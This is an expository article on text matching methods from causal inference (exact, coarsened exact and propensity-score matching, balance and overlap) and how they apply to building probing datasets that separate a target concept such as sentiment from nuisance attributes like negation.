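# Matching Methods for Text Data and Their Use in Building Probing Datasets

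## What text matching is for, and how probing datasets raise the same problem

Text matching is a family of statistical methods for comparing two groups of documents that differ in more than one way. For each document in one group, the researcher looks for one in the other group with similar topic, wording or length, drops the documents without a match, and compares the rest. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have matched people in this way since the 1940s, and *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) extended the idea to documents. Researchers who study language models face a similar problem. They train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to test whether it carries information about a property of the input, such as sentiment, but the texts used to train a probe often differ in other properties too.

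Roberts and colleagues' main example is censorship on Chinese social media. They wanted to know whether users who lose a post to the censors become more likely to lose further posts. Simply comparing censored with uncensored users cannot answer this, because the two groups write about different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users each write a post about protests and another 100 each write one about sport, and that censors delete 80 of the protest posts and 20 of the sport posts. Suppose the protest writers run a 30% risk of losing a later post and the sport writers a 10% risk, whether or not their first post was deleted, so deletion has no effect. The 100 users with a deleted post still face an average later risk of 26%, while the other 100 face 14%. Comparing protest posts only with protest posts, and sport posts only with sport posts, removes this 12-point gap.

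Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to recognize negative sentiment in short Amazon reviews. In the training data, 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones contained negations such as "not", "never" and "no". Given equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a rule that labels a review negative if it contains a negation and positive otherwise would be right 67% of the time without detecting any opinion. A probe trained on such reviews can learn the same cue.

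### Treatment, outcome and confounder

In the censorship case, the *treatment* is the deletion of a post. The variable T equals 1 for treated documents and 0 for controls. The *outcome* Y is what the researcher compares between the groups, here the rate at which the user's later posts disappear. A *confounder* is a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome and so distorts a simple comparison of the groups. Topic is one confounder, and Roberts and colleagues point out that wording can be another. Of two posts about a large public march, the one that describes a political protest is more likely to be deleted than the one that describes a holiday parade.

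Each document has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and nobody ever sees both. Text matching usually aims at the average effect of the treatment on the treated, or ATT:

ATT = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1 ]

E stands for an average, and the condition after the bar restricts it to documents that received the treatment. This average can differ from the average effect over all documents when the effect varies between kinds of document. We observe Y(1) for users whose posts were censored. Their Y(0) is what would have happened if the censors had left the post alone, and matching estimates it from the outcomes of uncensored users with similar posts. Researchers commonly drop treated documents that have no acceptable match, and the estimate then applies only to those that remain.

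Whether the borrowing is legitimate depends partly on *balance*, meaning that the documents' measured attributes, written X, have the same distribution in both groups. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) defines matching broadly as any method that aims at balance. A researcher can check balance directly by comparing the groups attribute by attribute. But a randomized experiment makes the groups alike, up to chance, on every attribute, including those nobody recorded, while matching can ensure this only for the attributes the researcher measured.

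So the researcher has to assume that the measurements include every relevant confounder. This assumption is called *ignorability* and is written T ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | X, which means that among documents with the same X, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. The researcher cannot confirm this from the data. Stuart considers the assumption often more reasonable than it sounds, because controlling for a measured attribute also controls for unmeasured ones to the extent that they correlate with it.

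No two posts of any substantial length use exactly the same words, so the researcher matches on a summary, such as topic proportions or an embedding (a vector of numbers that represents the document). With text, the assumption therefore also requires that the summary retain the confounders. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) considers a simple case in which the confounding runs entirely through a document's mix of topics, and shows that the embedding is then an adequate control if different topic mixes never produce the same average embedding. A compact embedding is not necessarily an adequate control, because its geometry may have little to do with that of the text, in which case the researcher would be controlling for the wrong thing.

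The last requirement is *overlap*, also called positivity: 0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1 for every value of X that occurs. Documents with any given attributes must have some chance of being in either group. If censors deleted every post containing a certain phrase, no uncensored post with that phrase would be available for comparison. Describing the documents in more detail makes ignorability more plausible, because a confounder is less likely to be missing, but it makes overlap harder to achieve, because close counterparts are harder to find.

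### What text contributes to a causal study

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, reviewed studies that use text to remove confounding and distinguished two roles for the text. In one, the language itself is the confounder. For example, the content of a post affects both whether censors remove it and how much its author posts later. The topic of a research article affects both whether readers expect its author to be a woman and how many citations it receives, so a study of gender and citations has to hold topic fixed.

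In the other role, text stands in for a confounder that nobody recorded. The review's running example is the effect of smoking on life expectancy. Occupation may influence both, and a researcher without employment records might try to infer it from people's social media posts. Kiciman and colleagues, whose work the review covers, did something similar to estimate how drinking affects success at college. They had no demographic data on the more than 63,000 college students they studied on Twitter, so they used the students' earlier posts instead.

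How well text stands in for a missing variable depends on how accurately the variable can be inferred from it. Some researchers name the confounder in advance and measure it with a word list or a trained classifier, whose mistakes carry over into the estimate. Others condition on all the text they have and assume that a compact summary captures the relevant information. Keith and colleagues warn against this approach without human validation, because errors would go undetected. Roberts and colleagues also advise against conditioning on text that results from the treatment, because doing so introduces another bias.

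Nine of the 13 applications in the review's table used some form of matching. Regression would adjust for the same attributes through an assumed equation, but researchers in this field have favored matching, largely because a person can read a treated document alongside its match. They may notice that the summary fails to distinguish a protest from a parade, a mistake that a regression coefficient would not reveal.

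### Probes and nuisance attributes

A language model processes a text in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for every word or piece of a word. A *hidden state* is one of these vectors, or their average over the whole text. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score s = w·h + b. The *target concept* is the property the probe should detect, and it determines which examples are labeled positive or negative. In Klein's reviews it is negative sentiment, so a negative review counts as a positive example. A *nuisance attribute* is any other property that may differ between positives and negatives, such as negation, topic or length.

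Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a probe's measured performance depends on the dataset used for probing as well as on the model under study. Researchers usually report *decodability*, which is how well the probe predicts the labels of texts held out from training. Klein gives a small example of what decodability can miss. Let C be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, let N do the same for a nuisance, and compare two scores:

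s₁ = C  and  s₂ = C + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives, and both have perfect decodability. But s₂ also changes when only the nuisance changes, so someone who used it to track sentiment would be tracking negation as well.

Real probes vary in how closely they resemble s₂. Klein made negation agree with sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, then added or removed negations in test reviews while trying to preserve the opinion. These edits changed the scores of the most accurate probes by at most 12% of the gap between the classes. Several other nuisances changed the scores more.

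The two problems line up as follows.

| Causal study with text | Probing dataset |
|---|---|
| Treatment (deletion of a post) | Class label (negative or positive review) |
| Covariates, including confounders (topic, wording) | Nuisance attributes (negation, topic, length) |
| Outcome (later censorship) | Hidden state, or the probe score computed from it |
| Ignorability: no relevant confounder is missing from the covariates | No unlisted attribute separates the classes |
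| Overlap: similar documents occur in both groups | Each combination of nuisance attributes occurs in both classes |

### Where the correspondence is loose

In a causal study, balance is a means of estimating an average effect without bias, so a leftover difference is harmless if it is unrelated to the outcome. For a probing dataset, balance is itself the goal. The label should be independent of the nuisances, P(N | C = 1) = P(N | C = 0), so that using them does not help a probe predict the label.

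A dataset of 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews with Klein's rates of negation would have 640 negative and 300 positive reviews that contain a negation, which allows 300 pairs. The remaining 360 negative and 700 positive reviews allow 360 more. Matching keeps the 1,320 reviews in these pairs and discards about a third of the data. Negations then appear in about 45% of the reviews in each class, and the crude rule's accuracy falls from 67% to 50%.

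A class label is also an unusual treatment, since nobody assigned negative sentiment to some reviews and withheld it from others. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019) note that studies of text often have no treatment that could be randomized even in principle, as when comparing style between men and women. They still used matching to compare how 13 news sources cover the same stories, and they describe the result as a controlled comparison that need not be causal, which is roughly what a probing dataset requires.

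A probe requires controlling for more attributes. Stuart advises matching on variables related to both treatment and outcome, so an attribute unrelated to the outcome can usually be left out. A probe's list can't be shortened this way, because the model computes the hidden state from the text, and almost anything in the text may affect it. Negation is easy to count, but topic and writing quality have to be measured with a summary or a classifier, so the weaknesses of stand-ins apply here too. The words that express the label, such as sentiment, also express the other attributes, which threatens overlap in the way *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes for treatments that consist of words.

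A probe must also be trained, a step with no close parallel in a comparison of averages. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and found that the probes often classified accurately while still relying heavily on spurious correlations. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use a nuisance feature even when the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns linear classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose that the concept's own features separate the classes completely, and that some other feature happens to separate just those nearest examples. Giving that other feature some weight widens the margin, so training does so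 even though accuracy cannot improve. A nuisance can therefore be balanced over a whole dataset and still receive weight, if it happens to line up with the label among a few borderline texts.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows a further limit of making label and nuisance independent, which is that a classifier can still depend on the nuisance through features that mix the two. When label and nuisance are independent, a feature that reflects only the nuisance doesn't help predict the label, and a well-fitted classifier ignores it. But a mixed feature can still be predictive. For example, a direction in the hidden state might rise with negative opinion and fall with negation. Even in perfectly matched reviews, this direction carries information about opinion, so a probe may use it, and the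 probe's score will then shift when a writer replaces "bad" with "not good".

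## Exact, coarsened exact and propensity-score matching, step by step

After listing and measuring the nuisance attributes, a researcher has to decide which texts to keep. Exact matching, coarsened exact matching and propensity-score matching are three ways to do so. An invented dataset of 1,000 reviews can illustrate all three. It has 600 negative reviews, 384 of which contain a negation, and 400 positive reviews, 120 of which do. These shares, 64% and 30%, match Klein's. The negative reviews serve as the treated group and the positive reviews as the controls. Labeling reviews by negation alone is correct for 384 negative and 280 positive reviews, or 66.4% of the total.

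### Exact matching

Exact matching keeps a text only if the other class contains a text with identical values on every chosen attribute.

1. Record the chosen attributes for every text.
2. Put texts with the same values on all of them into one cell.
3. Delete any cell that contains only one class.
4. In each remaining cell, either pair the texts one to one, drawing at random from the larger class and discarding the surplus, or keep all of them (many-to-many matching) and correct for the unequal numbers with weights.

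Matching on negation alone gives two cells. The cell with negation yields 120 pairs. The cell without it holds 216 negative and 280 positive reviews, so it yields 216 pairs. One-to-one matching therefore keeps 672 texts. Negation now occurs in 35.7% of each class, so the negation rule performs no better than chance.

After exact matching, the chosen attributes have the same joint distribution in both classes, so no classifier that uses only those attributes can beat chance on the matched texts. This guarantee doesn't extend to unmatched attributes. Suppose 60% of the negative reviews and 26% of the positive ones have at least 100 words. If the cells have the sizes in the table below, matching on negation alone would leave long reviews at about 48% of the negative class and 28% of the positive class. Labeling every long review negative and every other review positive would then be right about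 60% of the time.

Researchers can also match with replacement, so that one text appears in several pairs. The 120 positive reviews with a negation could then be matched to all 384 negative ones, with each positive review used about three times. This is a reasonable way to avoid discarding treated units in a causal study, but it is riskier in a probing dataset because copies of one review could end up in both the training set and the test set.

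### Coarsened exact matching

Exact matching is often impractical for a variable like length. Few reviews have exactly the same number of words, so matching on word count would discard most of the data. Coarsened exact matching (CEM) instead treats nearby values as equal. In *Matching without Balance Checking*, King traces a version of this idea to the statistician William Cochran and to people who used it decades before him. Iacus, King and Porro (2012) introduced the modern form in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*.

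1. Cut each attribute into bins.
2. Put texts that fall into the same bin on every attribute into one cell.
3. Delete any cell that contains only one class.
4. Restore the original values of the texts that remain, then pair them one to one within cells or weight them.

With one cut at 100 words, the example has four cells.

| Cell | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Pairs | Weight of each positive review | Share negative |
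|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, 100 words or more | 288 | 56 | 56 | 3.43 | 0.84 |
| Negation, under 100 words | 96 | 64 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| No negation, 100 words or more | 72 | 48 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| No negation, under 100 words | 144 | 232 | 144 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

One-to-one matching now keeps 312 pairs, or 624 texts, 48 fewer than before. In each class, 38.5% of the reviews contain a negation and a third are long.

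The weights allow a researcher to keep all 1,000. Every treated unit gets a weight of 1, and every control in cell s gets

w = (m_C / m_T) × (m_T^s / m_C^s)

where m_T and m_C are the numbers of matched treated and control units overall, and m_T^s and m_C^s are the numbers in the cell. For a long positive review with a negation, this is (400/600) × (288/56) = 3.43. After weighting, 64% of the positive class contains a negation and 60% of it is long, as in the negative class. The price is that 56 reviews carry almost half the weight of the positive class, so a probe trained with these weights depends heavily on them.

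Iacus and colleagues recommend placing the cuts where the subject matter suggests them, for example splitting years of schooling at the point where students earn a diploma. Otherwise, software can choose the cuts. A common default is Sturges' rule, which uses log₂(n) + 1 bins, rounded up, for n units. Researchers can bin measured topic proportions the same way. Sorting documents by topic is itself a coarsening, because it treats documents with different wording as equal.

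CEM is attractive because the researcher sets the largest possible difference between matched texts in advance. Two matched texts can't differ on an attribute by more than the width of its bin, and narrowing the bins for one attribute, such as length, doesn't change the limits on the others.

Differences smaller than a bin survive, though, and they need not be random. Suppose that half of the long negative reviews exceed 200 words but only a quarter of the long positive ones do. Among equal numbers of the two, calling the reviews over 200 words negative would be right 62.5% of the time, even though the bins match perfectly. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, writes the leftover difference in cell c as

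δ_c = E[ X | T = 1, C = c ] − E[ X | T = 0, C = c ]

where C here stands for the binned attributes. More data only measures δ_c more precisely. When Wan raised the sample size in a simulation from 2,500 to 12,500, the imbalance under CEM did not approach zero.

In a causal study, the analyst can follow CEM with a regression on the original values, which Iacus and colleagues regard as the normal way to adjust for the imbalance that remains within bins. Probes are usually trained directly on the matched texts, without this adjustment, so the bins have to be narrow enough to keep that imbalance small.

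With narrow bins, there are soon too few texts to fill the cells. For 1,000 reviews, Sturges' rule gives 11 bins per attribute, so three continuous attributes make 1,331 cells, more than there are reviews. Wide bins lead to the same problem once there are enough attributes. Iacus and colleagues consider 10,000 observations on 20 unrelated variables, where even two bins per variable make more than a million cells. They add that variables in real data are usually correlated, so observations fall into far fewer cells, and that CEM has kept a reasonable number of observations in the datasets they have analyzed.

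Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) show the trade-off in *A Comparison of Methods for Estimating the Average Treatment Effect*. They simulated studies with three covariates and about 50 treated patients, and ran CEM with two and with five bins per covariate. When the outcome depended on the square of a covariate, CEM with two bins generally had the largest bias of the ten methods compared, while CEM with five bins had a fairly small bias. When all relationships were linear, both versions had little bias, but the five-bin estimates varied more from sample to sample.

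### Measuring balance

The usual measure of balance is the standardized mean difference, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

SMD = (x̄_T − x̄_C) / √( (s_T² + s_C²) / 2 )

Here x̄ is the mean of an attribute in a group and s² is its variance. For a yes-or-no attribute, the mean is the share p of texts that have it and the variance is p(1 − p). The original reviews have an SMD of 0.72 for negation and 0.73 for length over 100 words. Matching on negation alone reduces these to 0 and 0.43, and matching on both attributes reduces both SMDs to 0. Keith and colleagues define the SMD slightly differently, dividing by the standard deviation of the treated group alone, which gives 0.71 instead of 0.72 for negation.

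An SMD compares the average of one attribute at a time, so it can miss differences in how attributes combine. For example, half the negative reviews might be short with a negation and half long without one, while half the positive reviews are short without a negation and half long with one. The SMDs for length and negation are then both zero, yet the two attributes together identify the class of every review.

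Iacus and colleagues use a measure that covers combinations. They sort the texts into cells and compare the share f of the treated group in each cell with the share g of the controls:

L₁ = ½ Σ | f − g |

L₁ is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. In the four cells above, it is 0.34 before matching. In a probing dataset with equally large classes, the best possible rule for predicting the class from the cell alone is right (1 + L₁)/2 of the time, which here is 67%. L₁ becomes less useful with many attributes, because nearly every text is alone in its cell and L₁ approaches 1 whether or not the classes differ.

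### Propensity-score matching

A researcher with too many attributes for cells can reduce them to a single number. The propensity score of a text is the probability that it belongs to the treated group, given its measured attributes:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

1. Estimate the score of every text, usually with a logistic regression of the label on the attributes.
2. Choose a distance, typically the difference between two scores or between their logits, ln(e / (1 − e)), and a caliper, the largest distance at which two texts may still be matched.
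3. Match each text in one class to the nearest text in the other class within the caliper.
4. Discard texts without a match and check balance on the attributes themselves. If it is poor, change the regression and start again.

In the third step, the researcher also chooses an algorithm. A greedy algorithm takes the texts one by one and gives each the best partner still available, while an optimal algorithm minimizes the total distance over all pairs. The researcher also decides whether to match with or without replacement, and whether to give each treated unit one control or several. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, two controls per treated unit gave less variable estimates than one, with about the same bias, as long as at most a third of the sample was treated. Wang and colleagues used a caliper of 0.2, Wan used 0.2 standard deviations of the logit, and another common choice is a quarter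 of a standard deviation of the score.

The justification for the method comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. They proved that the propensity score is a *balancing score*:

T ⊥ X | e(X)

Among units with the same score, treatment is independent of all the attributes used to compute it. If every text in a group has a 60% chance of being negative, whatever its attributes, then learning its attributes doesn't change that chance. Rosenbaum and Rubin also showed that if ignorability holds given X, it holds given e(X) alone, so adjusting for this one number removes the bias due to all measured attributes.

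In the example, no regression is needed to estimate the scores, because they are the shares of negative reviews in the last column of the table. Short reviews with a negation and long reviews without one both have a score of 0.60, so propensity-score matching treats them as interchangeable, although they differ on both attributes. Randomly pairing the 168 negative and 112 positive reviews with this score would match a short review with a long one in about 49% of pairs.

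The two classes are still comparable, because short reviews with a negation make up 57% of both the negative reviews with this score (96 of 168) and the positive ones (64 of 112). A random sample of 112 negative reviews will usually miss that proportion by about three reviews. CEM also yields 312 pairs in this example, but without this error, so the propensity score has no advantage here. It becomes useful when there are so many attributes that most cells contain a single text.

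With that many attributes, the researcher has to estimate the scores, but the theorem is about the true ones. Even with just these four cells, a logistic regression without an interaction term would get the scores wrong, because a negation raises the logit by 0.88 in short reviews and by 1.23 in long ones, and the model allows only one value for both. Iacus and colleagues use data on a job training program to illustrate how hard such errors are to correct. They added the square of participants' 1974 earnings to the regression to try to balance those earnings better. The regression fit the data better, but the gap in average earnings between the matched groups grew from $3,707 to $3,809.

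### King and Nielsen's objection and the replies

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, accept the theorem but object to matching on the score. They compare two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, a coin toss assigns each person to treatment or control, so the groups may differ by chance. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher first pairs people who are alike on every measured attribute and then tosses a coin within each pair, so the groups can't differ on those attributes. Matching on the attributes themselves approximates the fully blocked experiment, but propensity-score matching approximates only the completely randomized one, because people with equal scores can have different attributes.

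King and Nielsen argue that propensity-score matching can do harm as well as waste information. Researchers often tighten the caliper to get better matches. Once the remaining units have nearly the same score, the small differences in score no longer reflect meaningful differences in attributes, so tightening the caliper further in effect deletes units at random. Random deletion makes balance worse on average. For example, suppose the treated and control groups each contain one man and one woman. If one person is deleted at random from each group, half the time a man remains in one group and a woman in the other. King and Nielsen call this the propensity score paradox.

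They demonstrated it by simulating 100 datasets, each with 100 treated units, 100 controls and two covariates. For each caliper they estimated the treatment effect with 512 regression models and recorded how far the answers spread. As they tightened the caliper, the spread first fell and then rose sharply. It fell throughout when they matched on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two units are on all attributes at once, allowing for the spread of each attribute and the correlations among them. (A distance between text embeddings could serve the same purpose.)

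King and Nielsen found the same pattern in two published studies, one of civic education in Kenya with 3,141 survey responses and one of sudden cuts in foreign aid with 2,627 country-years. In the Kenyan data, one-to-one propensity-score matching made the groups less alike than they were before matching. In the aid data it improved balance at first, but in both studies every further tightening of the caliper increased the imbalance. They report similar results for almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets. Few users would have noticed, since only 6% of the 230 applied articles they read had repeatedly checked balance and revised the match.

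Wan replies that this imbalance is due to chance, not bias. Pairs with equal scores may differ, but the differences are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measures of imbalance ignore direction, so positive and negative differences cannot cancel. The measured imbalance grows as the caliper tightens because the sample shrinks, just as small randomized trials tend to be less balanced than large ones. Wan also rejects the test with 512 models because King and Nielsen assume that researchers may pick the largest estimate, and the largest of many estimates would be biased even in a randomized experiment.

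The disagreement is largely about what a researcher should want. Wan's measure averages the SMD over many simulated samples before taking its absolute value, so it shows whether a method produces systematic imbalance, but not whether a particular dataset is balanced. Someone building a probing dataset has only one dataset, and chance imbalance in it matters. Texts held out from the same matched dataset tend to share that imbalance, so a probe that relies on it can still score well on them. On this point, King and Nielsen's view fits probing better.

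The problem shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If 38% of texts have some attribute and matching balances it no better than random assignment would, 5,000 pairs would typically leave a gap of about one percentage point between the classes, and 312 pairs a gap of about four. Both gaps are much smaller than the 34 points in the original reviews, but a caliper that reduced 5,000 well-matched pairs to 312 would have made the dataset worse.

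### Simulations that compare CEM with propensity scores

Simulations by Iacus and colleagues and by Wan each favored the method their authors defend. Iacus and colleagues generated 5,000 datasets from the job training data with a true effect of $1,000. The average estimate was off by $260 with propensity-score matching and by less than $1 with CEM. The root mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was $1,058 for propensity-score matching and $111 for CEM. CEM used only 86 of the 151 treated units, but leaving out the rest did no harm because the effect was the same for everyone. However, Iacus and colleagues assigned treatment using a complicated formula and, as Wan points out, estimated the propensity scores with a model that did not fit it.

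Wan estimated the propensity scores with the correct model. In the main simulations, each dataset had 5,000 subjects, about 30% treated, and Wan varied the strength of the covariates across 300 sets of coefficients. Wan ran CEM twice, once with bins from Sturges' rule and once with three groups per covariate. Wan also ran a simulation 2,000 times with two covariates and a treatment effect that differed between subjects. The table gives the bias when about 10% of subjects were treated, with the root mean squared error in parentheses.

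| Method | Simple difference in means, linear data (true effect 0.72) | Regression without the nonlinear terms, nonlinear data (true effect 1.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 0.014 (0.078) | −0.005 (0.079) |
| CEM, bins from Sturges' rule | 0.036 (0.079) | −0.040 (0.087) |
| CEM, three groups | 0.511 (0.517) | −1.109 (1.117) |

With two covariates, fine bins and propensity scores gave almost equal results. Coarse binning clearly failed, with estimates off by more than half the true effect in both columns. With seven covariates, fine bins failed too. Sturges' rule gives 14 bins per covariate for 5,000 subjects, which makes about 105 million cells, and CEM discarded so much data that some estimates were extreme even when the regression was correct. Using three groups per covariate kept enough data and did slightly better than propensity scores when the regression after matching was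 correct, but worse when it was wrong.

Wan concludes that CEM can't replace propensity-score matching when there are many covariates. That holds if the propensity model is right, but Wan acknowledges earlier findings that CEM can be less biased when the model is wrong. Nobody knows the correct model for the relation between a text's label and its length, topic and style. For a handful of attributes with natural categories, exact matching or CEM with narrow bins is therefore safer, because its guarantee doesn't depend on a model. With more attributes, propensity-score matching may be the only practical option of the three, and the researcher then has to check balance on every attribute.

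### How discarding texts changes the population

All three methods usually discard texts, and the discarded texts are not a random sample. One-to-one CEM keeps 56 of the 288 long negative reviews with a negation, which reduces their share of the negative class from 48% to 18%. A probe trained on the matched set is therefore trained on relatively few of the most common kind of negative review, and its accuracy on that set may differ from its accuracy on reviews as people write them.

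In a causal study, dropping treated units can bias the estimate when the effect varies between them. In Wan's simulation, where the effect did vary, raising the treated share from 10% to 30% increased the bias of the simple difference after propensity-score matching from 0.014 to 0.108. There were fewer controls per treated subject, so some treated subjects went unmatched and the rest no longer represented the whole treated group. Wang and colleagues describe the same change in the treated group when overlap is poor.

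Iacus and colleagues show how much an estimated effect can depend on the discarded units. CEM matched 176 of the 297 participants in the job training program to people from a national survey. The matched participants were younger and earned less than the full group, and had middling levels of education. The program's estimated effect on their yearly earnings was −$1,224. Estimating the effect for all 297 required extrapolating to participants without close counterparts, and three ways of doing so gave −$555, −$1,323 and −$3,778. Iacus and colleagues, like King and Nielsen, consider it legitimate to report the effect for matched units only, as long as the researcher describes those units.

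Someone building a probing dataset can choose the mix of texts more freely, because the data don't have to recover the average effect for a fixed group of treated units. The 35.7% negation rate after exact matching resulted from how many reviews each cell happened to contain. Weighting as in CEM would set the rate to 64% in both classes. A researcher who wanted negation in exactly half of each class could instead draw 120 reviews with a negation and 120 without from each class, 480 in all. Label and negation are independent in all three versions, but each version represents a different mix of reviews. If a cell contains only one class, neither weighting nor sampling can supply the other, and the matched data give no evidence of how a probe handles such texts.

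## Why comparable documents disappear when the text reveals the label

A researcher who matches on one or two attributes occasionally loses a cell because it contains only one class. One-class cells become normal when the researcher matches on a detailed description of each text, such as an embedding. One reason is that more attributes make any two groups easier to tell apart. Text adds a second reason, which is that the documents in a probing dataset express the target concept, so a good description of a document includes its label.

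### Overlap with many attributes

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, examined a strict form of overlap that many estimators require:

a ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − a

Here e(X) is the propensity score and a is a fixed number such as 0.1. The condition applies to each document, but it also limits how much the two classes can differ overall. If every document has at least a 10% chance of belonging to the other class, no classifier that uses X can be right more than 90% of the time.

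Many small differences can together break this limit. Suppose 55% of negative reviews and 45% of positive ones have some attribute. If the classes are equally large, a rule that predicts the label from this attribute alone is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent attributes that each differ by this much, the best rule is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time.

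D'Amour and colleagues also derived a limit on the differences in means. For equally large classes and p uncorrelated attributes, each with a variance of 1 within the classes, it becomes

average difference in means ≤ √( 1/(a(1 − a)) − 4 ) / √p

With a = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.67/√p. Ten attributes may then differ by up to 0.84 standard deviations on average, 100 attributes by 0.27 and 1,000 by 0.08. Strict overlap on 1,000 unrelated attributes therefore requires classes that were almost balanced before matching. In the invented reviews, negation and length differed by more than 0.7. The limit is looser when attributes correlate, and it need not shrink at all as attributes are added if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation. The coordinates of an embedding usually correlate, so 768 of them constrain the classes less than 768 unrelated attributes would.

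Close matches also become scarcer as the number of attributes grows. *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference* (Clivio, Falck and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that the bias of nearest-neighbor matching can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/D) for N units and D attributes. At that rate, halving the bias takes four times as much data with two attributes and about a million times as much with 20.

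Compressing the attributes doesn't necessarily restore overlap. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that any summary that balances all the attributes must also determine the propensity score, so if the attributes together separate the classes, every such summary does too. A shorter summary can restore overlap only by omitting something that predicts the label, and the researcher has to decide what to omit.

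### When the label is part of the text

In the censorship study, a post is treated when censors delete it. Censors can delete one of two identical posts and miss the other, so even a complete description of the text doesn't fully determine whether a post was treated.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Dawoud and El-Shamy (2025) simulated a similar situation with 2,000 freelancers. Ability raised the freelancers' earnings and their likelihood of completing a training course, and it shaped the text of their profiles. A plain comparison overestimated the effect of training by 108%. Adjusting for structured data such as education reduced the error to 55%, and adding embeddings of the profiles reduced it to 24% or 10%, depending on the learning method. Trained and untrained freelancers of similar ability still existed because motivation and chance also influenced who took the course. The profiles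 came from templates chosen by ability, which made ability easier for the embeddings to capture than it would be in real profiles.

Text can also contain traces of a treatment that happened outside the text, for example when someone writes a profile after finishing a course. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference (2022)* points out that most earlier work assumed no such traces. As a remedy, it proposes text distillation, which means separating the parts of a document that reflect the treatment from those that reflect confounders.

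In a probing dataset, leakage is unavoidable. A review is negative because of what its author wrote, so the full text determines the label, and P(T = 1 | text) is 0 or 1. An embedding compresses the text but may keep this information. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) strengthened one internal feature of language models by varying amounts as the models responded to council speeches, political advertisements and Reddit comments. They then compared the fifth of the responses in which the feature was strongest with the fifth in which it was weakest. Embeddings from three ordinary models predicted almost perfectly which group a response belonged to.

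### How predictability limits overlap

Neubrander and colleagues turn this problem into a number. Let b be a representation of the text, and let e_b be the probability that a document is in the treated class given its representation. The *Bayes error* is

R = E[ min( e_b, 1 − e_b ) ]

This is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach using b. It is 0 if the representation determines the label, which Neubrander and colleagues call exact encoding, and 0.5 if the representation is useless and the classes are equally large. For any a between 0 and 0.5, they prove that

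P( a ≤ e_b ≤ 1 − a ) ≤ R / a

R is at least a times the share of documents whose propensity lies between a and 1 − a, because each of those documents contributes at least a to the average that defines R and every other document contributes at least 0. D'Amour and colleagues had proved the same inequality to show how much of a sample a researcher must discard to obtain a given degree of overlap.

If R = 0.02 and a = 0.1, at most 20% of documents have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. In a dataset of 10,000 documents, at least 8,000 would have no comparable document in the other class. If the text encodes the label exactly, R is 0, every propensity is 0 or 1, and no documents are comparable across classes.

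Nobody observes R directly, but it can't exceed the true error rate of any classifier trained on the representation. At a = 0.1, a classifier that is right 98% of the time on a large held-out set implies a limit of about 20%, and one that is right 99.5% of the time implies 5%. The bound gives no information at this value of a once R reaches 0.1. High decodability is therefore a warning sign in a representation meant for matching, although researchers usually welcome it in a probe.

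The true share can be well below the bound. Suppose an embedding has a sentiment coordinate that is normally distributed in each class, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for negative reviews and −2 for positive ones. If the classes are equally large, R is about 0.023 and the bound is 23%, but only about 7% of reviews have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. The negative reviews among them average 0.18 on this coordinate, compared with 2 for all negative reviews.

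When an embedding encodes sentiment, the reviews with a close match in the other class are lukewarm, mixed, sarcastic or mislabeled. Matching on it with a caliper would produce a small dataset whose classes are similar in topic and wording, but also in sentiment, the one way they should differ. Without a caliper, every review would get a nearest neighbor in the other class, but most pairs would be far apart, and the algorithm would still pair reviews partly by how similar their opinions were.

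### Deleting or replacing the words that define the label

Neubrander and colleagues propose to remove the label's cues from the text before computing a representation. Let Z be the confounders and W⁻ the text after the removal. Their guarantee requires that

T ⊥ W⁻ | Z

In other words, the remaining text provides information about the label only through the confounders. If the confounders satisfy strict overlap, then any representation computed from W⁻ satisfies it with the same a, because the propensity at a given value of the representation is an average of the confounders' propensities over the documents with that value. Those propensities all lie between a and 1 − a, so their average does too.

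In *deletion masking*, the researcher lists the words that define the label, such as "loved" and "hated", and deletes them. This meets the condition if those words alone determine the label and everything else in the text relates to the label only through the confounders. The method suits word counts and topic proportions, which ignore word order and so contain no trace of a deleted word.

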